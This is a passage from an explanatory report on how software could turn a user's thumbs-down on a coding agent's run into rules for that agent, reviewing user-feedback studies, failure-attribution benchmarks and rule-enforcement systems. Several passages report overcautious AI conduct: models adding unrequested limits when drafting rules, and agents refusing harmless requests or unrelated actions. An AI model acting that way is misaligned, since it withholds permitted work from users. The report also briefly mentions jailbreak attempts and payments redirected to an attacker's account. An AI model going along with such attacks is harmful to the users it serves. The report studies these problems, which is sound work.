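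Automatic detection was much worse. Given whole conversations and some worked examples, GPT-4o-mini correctly judged whether a message contained feedback only 41.6% of the time. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually did. On short excerpts that all ended in feedback, its accuracy was 81.1%. Its accuracy on whole conversations was higher, at 55.4%, when it also had to distinguish praise from complaint. That task should be harder, so the exact figures deserve little weight. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model now.

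Praise was a poor guide to quality. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to jailbreak the model, or talk it out of its safety rules. But the praised prompts in WildChat were also the best written and most demanding. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as before praise. People may dislike refusals, as Nahar and colleagues found, but refusals were too rare in these logs to explain many of the complaints.

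Liu and colleagues then tried to improve two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, using this feedback. The original answers in the logs came mostly from Vicuna-13B and 2023 versions of GPT. In one condition, the researchers used KTO, the method described earlier that learns from good and bad labels alone. In the others, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the small models to imitate. These are the results with WildChat data, with GPT-4 as the judge:

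| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO, using only whether feedback was good or bad | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

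Using the content of complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the benchmark. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and come from real users, it did worse than ignoring the complaints and answering random prompts. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Training on good and bad labels alone helped Mistral, but it barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and slightly lowered its WildBench score.

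### The case for keeping the signal

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that these results reflect flaws in the language models used as judges, rather than user feedback being too noisy to use. They took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software and mathematics, and had a model insert four kinds of error. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Another model then revised each answer, with or without simulated feedback.

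On a subset of the questions, they varied how much the feedback revealed. The table gives the share of errors that the revision fixed:

| Feedback to the reviser | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Something is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| What is wrong and how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row is the closest to a thumbs-down. A bare verdict produced about a third of the improvement that a full explanation did, which is a lot for one bit of information. But in the experiment, the verdict was always correct and always about the answer, and the model could reread that answer to look for the mistake. None of this is guaranteed when a user clicks thumbs-down on a finished task. Finding an error in one answer is also easier than deciding what an agent should never do again.

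The researchers selected cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge which revision was better. It chose the corrected one in 80.9% of cases when the smaller model had written both revisions, and in 54.6% when the larger model had. For complaints from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. The judge tended to favour improvements in style. It was also least accurate on errors that a similar model had failed to find without feedback, which suggests that the feedback contained information these models could not have inferred without it.

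This is a strong argument against discarding user feedback on the grounds that a language model rated it worthless, but it leaves some of the New York results unexplained. The same GPT-4 judge scored both benchmarks, so bias in the judge alone does not explain why scores rose on one and fell on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models. Their evidence from real conversations is also weaker than their evidence from inserted errors. When a person checked whether the revisions had addressed the feedback, agreement with the automatic assessment had a kappa of 0.81 for inserted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints.

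A second study, *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026), supports the view that a transcript leaves out much of what the user thinks. It used 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them, and tested how well different methods could pick out the user messages that followed those responses. These were 17.8% of the messages, which is also what random guessing would score on the study's measure. The best method scored 33.2%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when given only the user's message, and 19.9% when also given the response the user was reacting to.

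Much of the difficulty comes from the messages themselves. One dissatisfied user, who had just asked for "10 more" ideas, wrote only "5 more". Elsewhere in the dataset, dissatisfied and content users wrote very similar messages. The scores are imprecise because there are so few conversations, but they suggest that a click can reveal dissatisfaction that software would miss in the text.

A tool that asks a language model to confirm a complaint before writing a rule would catch some slips and unfair verdicts, but for this reason it might also discard the complaints that contain the most new information. The paper-reviewing figures have the same weakness, because some points that the language model called correct may have been wrong for reasons that only the paper's author knew.

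### What paid raters have that users lack

RLHF has traditionally relied on people paid to judge a model's outputs. Selective rating is much less of a problem with them because the model's developer decides which outputs they see. They can also compare two answers to the same question, as the annotators did for the helpfulness data that Han and colleagues used. Comparing answers is easier than deciding whether a single answer deserves a thumbs-down.

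Paid raters also work from guidelines, which can tell them to approve a correct refusal even if it would irritate them as users. Han and colleagues report a negative correlation between the scores from their heart-predicting model and those from a safety model trained on annotators' judgements. Guidelines may partly explain this, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because users and annotators also differed in their training and in the conversations they saw.

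A thumbs-down from one developer about one task has no second rater, so nobody can calculate its reliability. When several people judge the same output, a developer can measure how often they agree and investigate disagreements. Even trained readers disagree fairly often. Two Google researchers who used a shared protocol to label the sentiment of developers' messages reached a kappa of 0.72, close to the New York figure.

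Some disagreement reflects differences in what users want rather than error. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected complaints from real conversations, a language model judged that only 47.9% would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these judgements. In their example of a complaint that would not apply to everyone, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. Someone writing a rule for that user's own agent has good reason to keep that complaint, even though it makes sense to leave it out when training a model for the public. No paid rater could have supplied it, because only the user knew what they wanted.

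A paid rater also judges one identified answer, whereas the click on the build repair covers six actions.

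## Working out which action the user disapproved of

Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem: one verdict arrives after a long sequence of actions, and somebody has to work out what each action contributed to it. In the build repair, the software has to divide a single thumbs-down among three edits, a test run, a deletion and a push. Quite different causes could produce the same click:

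- a single action, such as deleting the cache folder;
- a combination, if the developer accepts edits to the build configuration and accepts pushes, but not pushing a changed configuration to colleagues;
- an omission, if the agent never mentioned that it had changed the configuration;
- the developer's own request, if they asked for a repair but really wanted a diagnosis;
- an outside failure, such as a build server that crashed after the push.

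Banning one action is appropriate only when the user disapproved of that action alone. A ban is too broad when the user disapproved of a combination of actions, and it cannot fix an omission, because it only removes options. Suppose the agent had a 1% chance of reporting the changed configuration and a 30% chance of deleting the cache instead. If a rule forbids the deletion and the probabilities of the other options increase proportionally, the chance of a report rises to 0.01/0.7, or about 1.4%. Software could instead block the push until the agent reports the change, but it would first have to detect that the report was missing, and a log records only what the agent did.

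Failures that the agent didn't cause are common enough to matter. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs by agents that used external tools, and set 12 aside because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

### The odds of banning an innocent action

Suppose software writes a ban after each of 100 thumbs-downs on runs like the build repair. In 60 cases, the developer objected to a single action: 18 times to the push, 18 to the deletion, and six to each of the other four actions. The other 40 thumbs-downs had one of the other causes, so banning any single action would forbid something the developer did not mind in itself. These numbers are only illustrative.

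| How the software assigns blame | Accuracy when one action is to blame | Correct bans | Bans on an innocent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.7% | 10 | 90 |
| To the last action | 30% | 18 | 82 |
| By automated diagnosis | 54% | 32 | 68 |
| By perfect diagnosis | 100% | 60 | 40 |

Blaming a random action is right one time in six whatever the developers dislike, while the accuracy of blaming the last action depends entirely on how often they dislike the push. The 54% comes from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), in which the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the faulty step in 54.1% of 37 coding failures. Banning all six actions would always block the one the developer disliked, but it would also block five acceptable ones.

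If the software must choose an action to ban every time the user disapproves, even perfect diagnosis produces 40 bad bans. A diagnostic tool therefore needs the option of banning nothing.

### How well software diagnoses failed runs

Automated failure attribution uses software to read the log of a failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. Much of the research on it uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. People marked the responsible agent and the first decisive error in each run. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 runs, and people designed them in the other 58. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the benchmark's original accuracies for identifying the step as 25.5% for the algorithm-generated teams and 8.8% for the hand-designed ones.

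Those figures have since risen a good deal. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a method running on Claude Opus 5 found the exact step in 55.2% of the algorithm-generated runs and the right agent in 71.2%. On the hand-designed runs, it found the exact step in 29.3%, level with the best earlier methods. It found the right agent in 63.8% of those runs, compared with 72.4% for an earlier method, CHIEF.

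Finding the right agent doesn't help a developer who uses only one. It is also much easier than finding the right step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-designed runs but the right step in only 6.9%. Near misses are also of little use for writing rules. A baseline in *DeFA* (2026) that reads a log one step at a time found the exact step in 27.2% of runs and came within three steps in 60.9%. In the build repair, every step except the first edit is within three steps of the deletion.

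Runs by a single agent may be much easier to diagnose. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves them out of its tests because attribution on the single-agent part of a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, is "nearly saturated". That benchmark has 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026), so they know which step caused each failure. But an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes by itself. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, a trained classifier beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 13.9 percentage points on inserted failures but trailed it by 23.6 points on natural ones. High scores on inserted errors are therefore weak evidence of how well a method diagnoses natural ones.

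### Why blaming the last step looks better than it is

Naagarajan and Streif found that always picking the last step, without reading anything, could beat every method they tested. They studied customer-service agents at a simulated airline and a simulated shop, where success depended on the final state of a database. For each failed run, they replayed the agent's changes and checked after each one whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. They defined the decisive step as the first change that made the goal unreachable.

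Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a decisive step that replay could confirm. In the others, the agent stopped too early, and the benchmark by convention labeled the point where it stopped. On three sets of runs dominated by these omissions, blaming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. On failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, it did little better than chance.

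This matters for rules because the agent often gave up by handing the customer to a human. A tool that attributed the user's disapproval to the last action would ban the hand-off. The agent could then no longer ask for help, and it still wouldn't have learned what it had left undone.

The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step varied widely. For one model, it was 2.3% at the shop and 36.4% at the airline. For GPT-4.1, it reached 87.4% on a set of telephone-support tasks. For a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, it was 7.6% of 198 failures. One likely reason for the low figure is that an agent can usually edit a file again, so few edits put the goal out of reach.

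Many runs also contain more than one mistake. Naagarajan and Streif counted several marked errors in 81% of the 143 runs in another benchmark, TRAIL, with an average of four per run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several plausible causes, and that language models did poorly in earlier studies largely because the benchmarks accepted only one. If so, the models understand failures better than the accuracy figures above suggest. The risk of banning the wrong action is no lower, though, because a rule based on a plausible alternative explanation can still forbid something the user was happy with.

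All of these benchmarks also start from a task that failed. But a developer can dislike a run that succeeded, and no test of the final result would detect that. For example, the build may work, but the developer wanted to see the changes before the agent pushed them.

### Learning a constraint from many verdicts

Another line of research collects verdicts on many runs and looks for actions that tend to appear in the rejected ones, rather than diagnosing each run separately. Most of this work involves training simulated robots.

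Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, start with runs that a rater has accepted or rejected as a whole. They assume that a violation cannot be undone, so a run that has become unacceptable stays unacceptable. Their model gives each step a factor p between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors to estimate the probability that the run is acceptable:

$$\hat{P}(\text{acceptable}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

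A factor near 1 means the step added little evidence of a violation, while a low factor means the step may be the one the user disapproved of. Suppose the model gives 0.98 to each of the three edits and to the test run, 0.5 to the deletion, and 0.9 to the push. The product is 0.42, so the run was probably unacceptable. Taking the negative logarithm of each factor turns the product into a sum. The deletion contributes 0.69 of the total of 0.88, or 79% of the blame.

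A small neural network takes each run as input and is trained to output factors whose product matches the verdict on that run. A standard algorithm then trains the robot to earn reward while keeping the sum of the factors' negative logarithms low. The system requests verdicts on the new runs for which its predictions are least certain, then repeats the process.

On 12 simulated tasks, the trained robots kept the average number of unsafe steps below a hidden limit of 25. Training used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled runs per task, and a version with 1,000 also stayed within the limit. But most of these runs had many verdicts, because the labels also recorded whether a violation had occurred at regular checkpoints. A 1,000-step run with a checkpoint every 20 steps had 50 verdicts. Low and colleagues also tried a single verdict at the end of each run, which is closer to a thumbs-down on a finished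 task. With 5,000 runs per task, the robots stayed within the limit on two of four tasks, slightly exceeded it on a third, and averaged 50.8 unsafe steps on the fourth.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use verdicts on stretches of a run, which can be as long as the whole run. A stretch is unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. They start from the same multiplication, but the product shrinks towards zero over long stretches and makes training unstable. Their solution is to give every step the verdict of its stretch and let the conflicting labels compete. The estimated probability that an action is safe in a given situation then becomes a simple ratio:

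$$P_{\text{safe}} = \frac{G}{G+B}$$

Here G measures how often the action appears in that situation in approved stretches, and B measures how often it does so in rejected ones. The method treats the action as unsafe if the ratio is below one half. After the thumbs-down on the build repair, all six actions score 0, so the method treats them all as unsafe. If the developer then approves a run with the same edits, tests and push but no deletion, the scores of those five actions rise to one half, and only the deletion is still treated as unsafe.

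This method can wrongly blame an action that occurs only in runs that are often rejected for other reasons. Suppose the agent deletes the cache only during difficult repairs, and developers reject 60% of those for unrelated reasons. The deletion's score settles at 0.4, and more runs of the same kind won't correct it. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with correct verdicts and enough data, their method can mistake a safe action for an unsafe one but never the reverse. Only verdicts on single steps guarantee that the mistake disappears. If software turned these estimates into hard constraints, each such mistake would block a safe action.

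In simulations, the method made about 1,950 requests for feedback on average. In seven of 11 environments, it reached roughly 80% of the performance of an algorithm given the true costs. Chirra and colleagues had to use verdicts on single steps for the tests with small obstacles and for simulated driving. An untrained driver was so dangerous that a rater would have rejected every longer stretch, leaving no approved runs for comparison.

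A stop signal carries extra information because it arrives at a particular moment. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a supervisor stops an agent because of the danger they expect next:

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\left(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\right)$$

The function c measures the danger of each action, and π is how the supervisor believes the agent behaves. A larger α makes the supervisor more cautious, and γ reduces the weight of distant dangers. With the simulation's settings of α = 1 and γ = 0.8, a danger of size 1 leads to a stop 63% of the time if it is immediate and 28% if it is five steps away. If a developer halts the agent during the test run because they expect a push, the model can attribute the stop to the push. Blaming the last action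 would instead ban the tests.

The agent estimates c by Bayesian inference, using both the stops and the stretches where nobody intervened, and then changes its behaviour to avoid the danger. After 100 rounds of ten pieces of feedback each from a simulated supervisor, it earned about five times the reward of the best agent trained without feedback. Poletti and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers when they would stop the agent in a set of videos. With a suitable γ, the model came close to the typical human stopping time in three of the four videos they plotted.

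Stops still leave much about a user's preferences undetermined. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that stops narrow them down less than comparisons between runs do, because each stop compares a run only with an earlier part of itself.

*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids credit assignment by assuming a noisy safe-or-unsafe label for every step. It models the chance of a "safe" label as a logistic function of a weighted sum of the action's known features. The algorithm estimates the weights, allows pessimistically for uncertainty, and chooses only actions that it predicts will leave a safe option later. Under several assumptions, including that a cautious policy is already known, every step in a run is safe with high probability. In the experiments, the algorithm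 was safer than earlier methods, with little loss of reward.

### What carries over to one developer's clicks

Outside simulation, an action that also appears in approved runs is still less likely to be the one the user disapproved of. But most of the conditions that made comparing runs effective in simulation do not hold.

| Condition | In the experiments | With one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Many verdicts | Usually 1,000 or more, sometimes one for every step | About one every four months, at the rate in Google's logs |
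| A consistent rater | Mostly a program applying a fixed definition of safety | A person with changing moods and incomplete information |
| A fixed constraint | The hidden limit stayed the same throughout training | The developer may allow pushes once colleagues have to review them |
| Recurring actions | A robot uses the same few controls in similar situations | Commands, files and repositories keep changing |

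A developer who gives one rating every four months would need 333 years to give 1,000. Pooling ratings from many developers would solve the shortage, but the result would describe what developers usually dislike rather than what this one dislikes.

With a single rejected run, the TraCeS equation has no unique solution, because setting any one of the six factors to zero explains the verdict perfectly. Low and colleagues warn that even with plenty of data, their step scores, though useful for controlling the robot, do not necessarily recover the true cost of each step.

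They also simulated inconsistent raters by flipping some of the verdicts at random. With 5% of verdicts wrong, the robots exceeded the limit on one of four tasks, and with 20% wrong they exceeded it on three. In a small test with a human annotator and 100 labelled runs, the trained robot stayed upright in 66.7% of trials, compared with 50.0% for the method of Chirra and colleagues. This is encouraging for so few labels, but a fall is much easier to recognise than a breach of one developer's unstated preferences.

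The assumption that a violation cannot be undone also fits coding poorly. An agent may delete a folder and restore it a minute later, and the developer may not mind. An omission, such as failing to report changes, becomes a violation only when the task ends, so no earlier action can be identified as the violation.

### Asking, rating and replaying

Designers can avoid much of this guesswork by putting a thumbs-down button beside every tool call, which would tie each verdict to one action. Chirra and colleagues' result supports this approach. But few users rate even a whole task, and fewer will inspect every command.

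Asking about checkpoints takes less effort. If the developer was content after the test run but not at the end, and a single action caused the disapproval, it must have been the deletion or the push, and one more question identifies which. Halving the remaining possibilities this way finds one disapproved action among six in at most three questions.

The software could instead list the six actions and ask the developer which one they objected to. The other options would be a combination of actions, something the agent failed to do, the result, and a problem the agent did not cause. Suppose half of the developers in the earlier example answer, all of them correctly, and the software writes a ban only when they name a single action. The 100 complaints then lead to 30 correct bans and no wrong ones, compared with 32 correct and 68 wrong from automated diagnosis. Real answers would contain some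 mistakes, but the comparison shows how much the software gains by doing nothing when it gets no answer.

Asking what the agent should have done provides even more information. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which people correct a robot by indicating a direction, such as left or right, but not how far to move. Each correction rules out some of the safety constraints the person might have in mind. People taught a robot arm to carry and pour water safely with tens of corrections, whereas the methods that rely on accept-or-reject verdicts typically used a thousand or more. The algorithm can also detect that none of the constraints it can express matches what the person wants. Thumbs-downs on a build repair would not reveal this, however many the user gave.

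When the user does not answer, software can replay the task to test whether the suspected action caused the problem. It restores the repository to its original state, repeats the run without the deletion, and checks whether the build still fails. *AgenTracer*, which trains a model to diagnose failed runs, uses such replays to label its training data. Because an agent may act differently once the deletion is removed, the software should repeat the test several times. It also has to use a copy of the shared repository, since colleagues may already have downloaded the pushed changes.

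Removing one action at a time can mislead when causes interact. If two edits each break the build, removing only one leaves it broken, so neither appears to be a cause. If the build breaks only when both edits are present, removing either one fixes it, so each appears to be the cause by itself. Testing every combination of the six actions would take 63 replays. If the user objected to a missing step, there is no action to remove, so the software would have to guess the step and add it.

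Replay also depends on a result that software can measure. Replay can show that the deletion broke the build, but if the developer objected to the push itself, they would have to look at the new run and say whether they still disapprove.

A diagnosis can still be useful as a suggestion. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a system for improving the software around a coding agent. The system passes on the leading explanation for a failure, along with the evidence for rival explanations. It also records conflicts between the agent's changes and the hidden tests that look like ordinary mistakes in the agent's own log. A rule-writing tool could use such a report to list the most likely actions first when it asks the developer which one they disapproved of, and leave the decision to the developer, who alone knows why they clicked.

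## Writing a general rule from one complaint

Suppose the developer answers that they disliked the deletion. The agent had run "rm -rf .cache" without asking, while the build was failing. The developer still hasn't said which future actions a rule should cover. They may want the agent never to run that exact command, never to remove that folder by any means, to ask before it deletes anything, or never to delete anything. Each of these rules would have prevented the complaint.

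### How many rules fit one case

Six yes-or-no features are enough to show the size of the problem. The call deletes something, its target is a whole folder, the folder holds build results, the work is in this repository, the agent did not ask first, and the build was failing. A simple rule requires some set S of these features and blocks any call that has all of them. If φ(α) is the set of features that call α has, then

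$$\text{the rule blocks } \alpha \iff S \subseteq \varphi(\alpha)$$

The disliked deletion has all six features, so a rule blocks it whichever of them S contains. There are 2⁶ = 64 such rules, from one that blocks only calls with all six features to one that requires no features and so blocks every call.

Now suppose the developer approves the same deletion on another day because the agent asked first. The approved call shares five features with the disliked one. The 2⁵ = 32 rules that use only those five would have blocked it, so they are wrong, and every remaining rule applies only when the agent did not ask. Next, the developer objects when the agent deletes a log file without asking, in a different repository with a working build. The two complaints share only the deletion and the failure to ask, so the only rules that fit all three verdicts are "ask before deleting" and "ask before doing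 anything".

A complaint can rule out only those rules that would have allowed the action the user complained about. A ban on every call would have allowed none of these actions, so only an approved action can rule it out. Software that learns from thumbs-downs alone therefore never gets evidence against banning every call. Silence is only weak evidence of approval, so approved actions have to come from thumbs-ups or from somebody who reviews past actions.

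A person who wanted to help would guess why the developer complained about the deleted cache, because different reasons lead to different rules. If the cache takes an hour to regenerate, the developer would probably also object to a compiler settings change that makes the cache useless without deleting it. If the developer complained because a colleague had left notes in the folder, a rule against deleting other caches would be pointless.

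### Feedback in words can still spread too far

Language models often apply written feedback where it doesn't belong. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied requests such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." It tested Mistral-7B, a small model, on 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts, and scored how much the model's answers changed, with 1 as the largest change. When the prompt included the feedback and an instruction to apply it selectively, the score was 0.68 where the feedback applied and 0.50 where it didn't. Asking the model to reason about relevance first reduced the unwanted change to 0.25, but also reduced the wanted change to 0.40.

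The paper's remedy, C3PO, uses GPT-4 to write prompts to which the feedback applies and similar prompts to which it does not, then adds a set of unrelated prompts. Training changes the model's answers to the first group and preserves its original answers to the rest. This gave scores of 0.56 where the feedback applied and 0.15 where it did not. The similar prompts are the most useful part of the method for writing rules because, like the approved deletion above, they differ from the complaint in the feature that matters.

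Newer models have the same problem, and *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) traces it to deciding which preferences apply while preparing an answer. On a benchmark called BenchPreS, Gemma-4-31B correctly identified 99% of the preferences that did not apply when asked only for that decision. When it was asked to write the response, those same preferences leaked into its answers, with a leakage score of 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Mentioning in the prompt that an answer would be needed was enough to push the tested models towards applying preferences. Making the decision in a separate call first cut Gemma's leakage to 1.06 on BenchPreS, but only from 8.30 to 5.23 on another benchmark, RPEval. These preferences concerned text rather than commands, but the result favours having a separate check decide whether a rule applies, instead of leaving it to an agent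 in the middle of a task.

Models also make the opposite mistake of applying a preference too narrowly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that models followed a stated preference less well in new situations where the same reason applied than in the original situation. An agent told not to delete the cache because rebuilding is slow could therefore refuse to delete an unrelated folder and still change the compiler settings, even if that triggers the same slow rebuild.

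A model that drafts the rule itself may add restrictions nobody asked for. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) had eight versions of language models repair a rule that predicts when a simulated self-driving car will stay safely in its lane. The original rule mispredicted 27 of 198 test runs. All eight repaired rules predicted every run correctly, but they differed considerably. Some contained limits that the car's declared operating conditions did not support, such as "0 < x < 8" where the original had only "0 < x".

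The researchers concluded that language models tend to make a rule look safer by tightening it. A model could explain its changes well and still write poorly justified conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the top score for explaining its changes but only 0.2 out of 1 for whether its conditions were justified. The study covers one rule for one driving system, so it can't show how common the tendency is. It does show that 198 labelled cases may not be enough to determine which rule to choose, and a complaint provides only one case.

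### Patterns, similarity and judgement

The software also needs a way to recognise the calls that a rule covers. Each of the usual methods can fail in both directions:

| Method | Rule after the complaint | False block | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Block any command that contains "rm -rf .cache". | The agent searches the repository for scripts that contain that text. | The agent runs "find .cache -delete", which removes the same folder. |
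| Similarity to disliked cases | Block any command that closely resembles the disliked one. | The agent runs "rm -rf .cache-test" to remove a scratch folder it has just made. | The agent runs "make clean", which in this repository also deletes the cache. |
| Condition judged by a language model | Block any call that destroys build results that are slow to regenerate. | The agent deletes a spare copy of the cache, and the judge doesn't know that the original still exists. | The agent runs "./tidy.sh", and the judge receives the script's name but not its contents. |

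A text pattern is fast, and a developer can read it and predict what it will do. It works best when a tool has a few named arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. Shell commands are harder to match because there are many ways to write the same action.

Similarity avoids the need to write a general rule at all. Software converts each command into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the new command α with the disliked commands α₁, …, αₙ. It blocks the new command if

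$$\max_i \cos\big(e(\alpha),\, e(\alpha_i)\big) \ge \tau$$

Here e(α) is the embedding, cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and τ is a threshold that the designer chooses. Greptile, a code-review tool, filters its comments this way. Lowering τ catches more variants but also blocks more harmless commands. If the scratch-folder command resembles the disliked one more closely than "make clean" does, any τ low enough to catch "make clean" also blocks the scratch-folder command.

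A language model can recognise the same act in different words and take account of exceptions, but it makes mistakes. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list every rule that a conversation had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the list exactly right in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when invented concepts replaced the familiar ones. An exact match is a demanding standard because the policies average about 21 rules. A model that judged each of 21 rules correctly 97% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right only 53% of the time. The drop for rules with exceptions is more worrying for a personal agent, because "ask first, unless it's a folder you made yourself" is a normal rule for a developer to want.

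Models also differ in how often they make each kind of error. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent with the policy in its prompt still broke it in 14.8% of the episodes designed to provoke a violation, and rejected 8.8% of harmless requests. Among the separate guard models, PolicyGuard-4B blocked few harmless requests but missed more violations. Phi-4 blocked many harmless requests and still did not have the fewest misses.

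### Blocking until somebody clarifies the rule

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, presents a system that turns a project's written instructions into executable checks. It starts from a file such as AGENTS.md and uses the headings to work out where each instruction applies. If "Use pytest" appears under "Backend" and then "Testing", a language model rewrites it as a rule about backend tests. The system then sorts the rules into four groups:

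- Rules about commands become small programs that stand in for tools such as npm. When the agent calls npm, the stand-in runs first and can refuse.
- Rules about code style become searches through the structure of the source code.
- Rules about which parts of a program may depend on which become checks on a map of those dependencies.
- Rules that need judgement, such as respecting the boundaries between components, go to a language model, which can only issue a warning.

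A coding agent writes and tests the code for the checks. Developers can edit the checks before using them. Only the judgement rules need a language model for enforcement.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 real software problems from 12 Python projects. The projects had no instruction files, so a model wrote the files from each project's documentation and settings. ContextCov produced 788 checks. People reviewed 384 of the violations that the checks flagged in existing code and agreed with 82.8% of them.

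| Condition | Final changes with no violations | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Instruction file and criticism from a language model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Instruction file and ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance figures are biased in ContextCov's favour, because the same checks were used to guide its agent and to score it. An agent would get credit for obeying a mistaken check. The share of problems solved comes from the benchmark's own tests, so it is better evidence that the checks did no general harm. But results varied by project. On pylint, which had the most checks (135), the agent solved three of six problems with the file alone and none with the checks, although six problems are too few to show that the checks caused the drop.

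Sharma's policy is to read ambiguous instructions strictly. Given "Use pnpm", ContextCov blocks other package managers (npm, yarn and bun) throughout the project. Sharma accepts that this will sometimes be wrong, for example when the developer meant to rule out npm only in the /backend folder. A false block is visible and fixable, Sharma argues, whereas a missed violation may go unnoticed while similar ones accumulate. The developer can fix a false block by rewriting the instruction or adding an exception, and the agent can propose a correction. Sharma also considers an ambiguous instruction a defect, which blocking forces somebody to fix.

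This argument holds only if the developer wrote an instruction that can be repaired. A developer who wrote "Use pnpm" can add "in /backend", but one who clicked thumbs-down never wrote the rule and may not know that it exists. False blocks can also go unnoticed if nobody is watching. The agent may find a clumsier route or give up, and the developer will see a worse result without learning that a rule caused it.

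The cost of each error also matters. Let p be the probability that the developer would want this call blocked, c_miss the cost of wrongly allowing it, and c_block the cost of wrongly blocking it. Blocking is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{block}}}{c_{\text{block}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If the agent is about to delete the only copy of something, a miss might do 50 times as much harm as a false block, so blocking makes sense whenever p is above about 2%. If undoing the use of the wrong package manager takes about as much work as a false block wastes, p has to exceed 50%. Sharma's policy therefore suits irreversible actions much better than the choice of package manager. Where the software can pause and ask the user, that will often be better than either blocking the action or allowing it.

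Zhou and colleagues chose the opposite default in TellOnce, which leaves an ambiguous rule inactive. This is usually the better default for a rule guessed from a click. Even ContextCov is cautious when a language model makes the judgement, because Sharma did not want uncertain verdicts to stop the work.

### Testing a draft on past cases

A complaint doesn't include examples of approved behavior, but the agent's past work can supply them. If a draft rule would have blocked many earlier actions that caused no trouble, it is probably too broad.

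Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found in *NOMOS* that this kind of testing catches serious mistakes. Their system converts written company policies into checks on tool calls. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on every tool until the user had logged in. The ban covered the two tools that the agent needed to identify the user, so the agent could never have started. Of 79 drafts for an airline, 29 could not have worked. Checks on the form of the rules, which required no language model, repaired or rejected them.

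Other draft rules were well formed but wrong, and only replaying earlier transcripts revealed the errors. One rule would have refused 95.9% of a tool's calls in runs that had completed their tasks. The same condition refused no calls when attached to a different tool, so the mistake was in which tool the rule applied to.

The finished airline rules cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. In a separate banking test, a rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or already paid. It stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill from a new company, whose account number appeared only on the bill.

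Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Gym*, use past cases to adjust a rule as well as to reject it. Their example is an agent that processes invoices. An expert looks at a case and explains in ordinary language what the agent got wrong. A language model drafts a rule as a list of conditions that must all hold, and ordinary code then tests the draft:

1. The code checks that the rule has a valid form.
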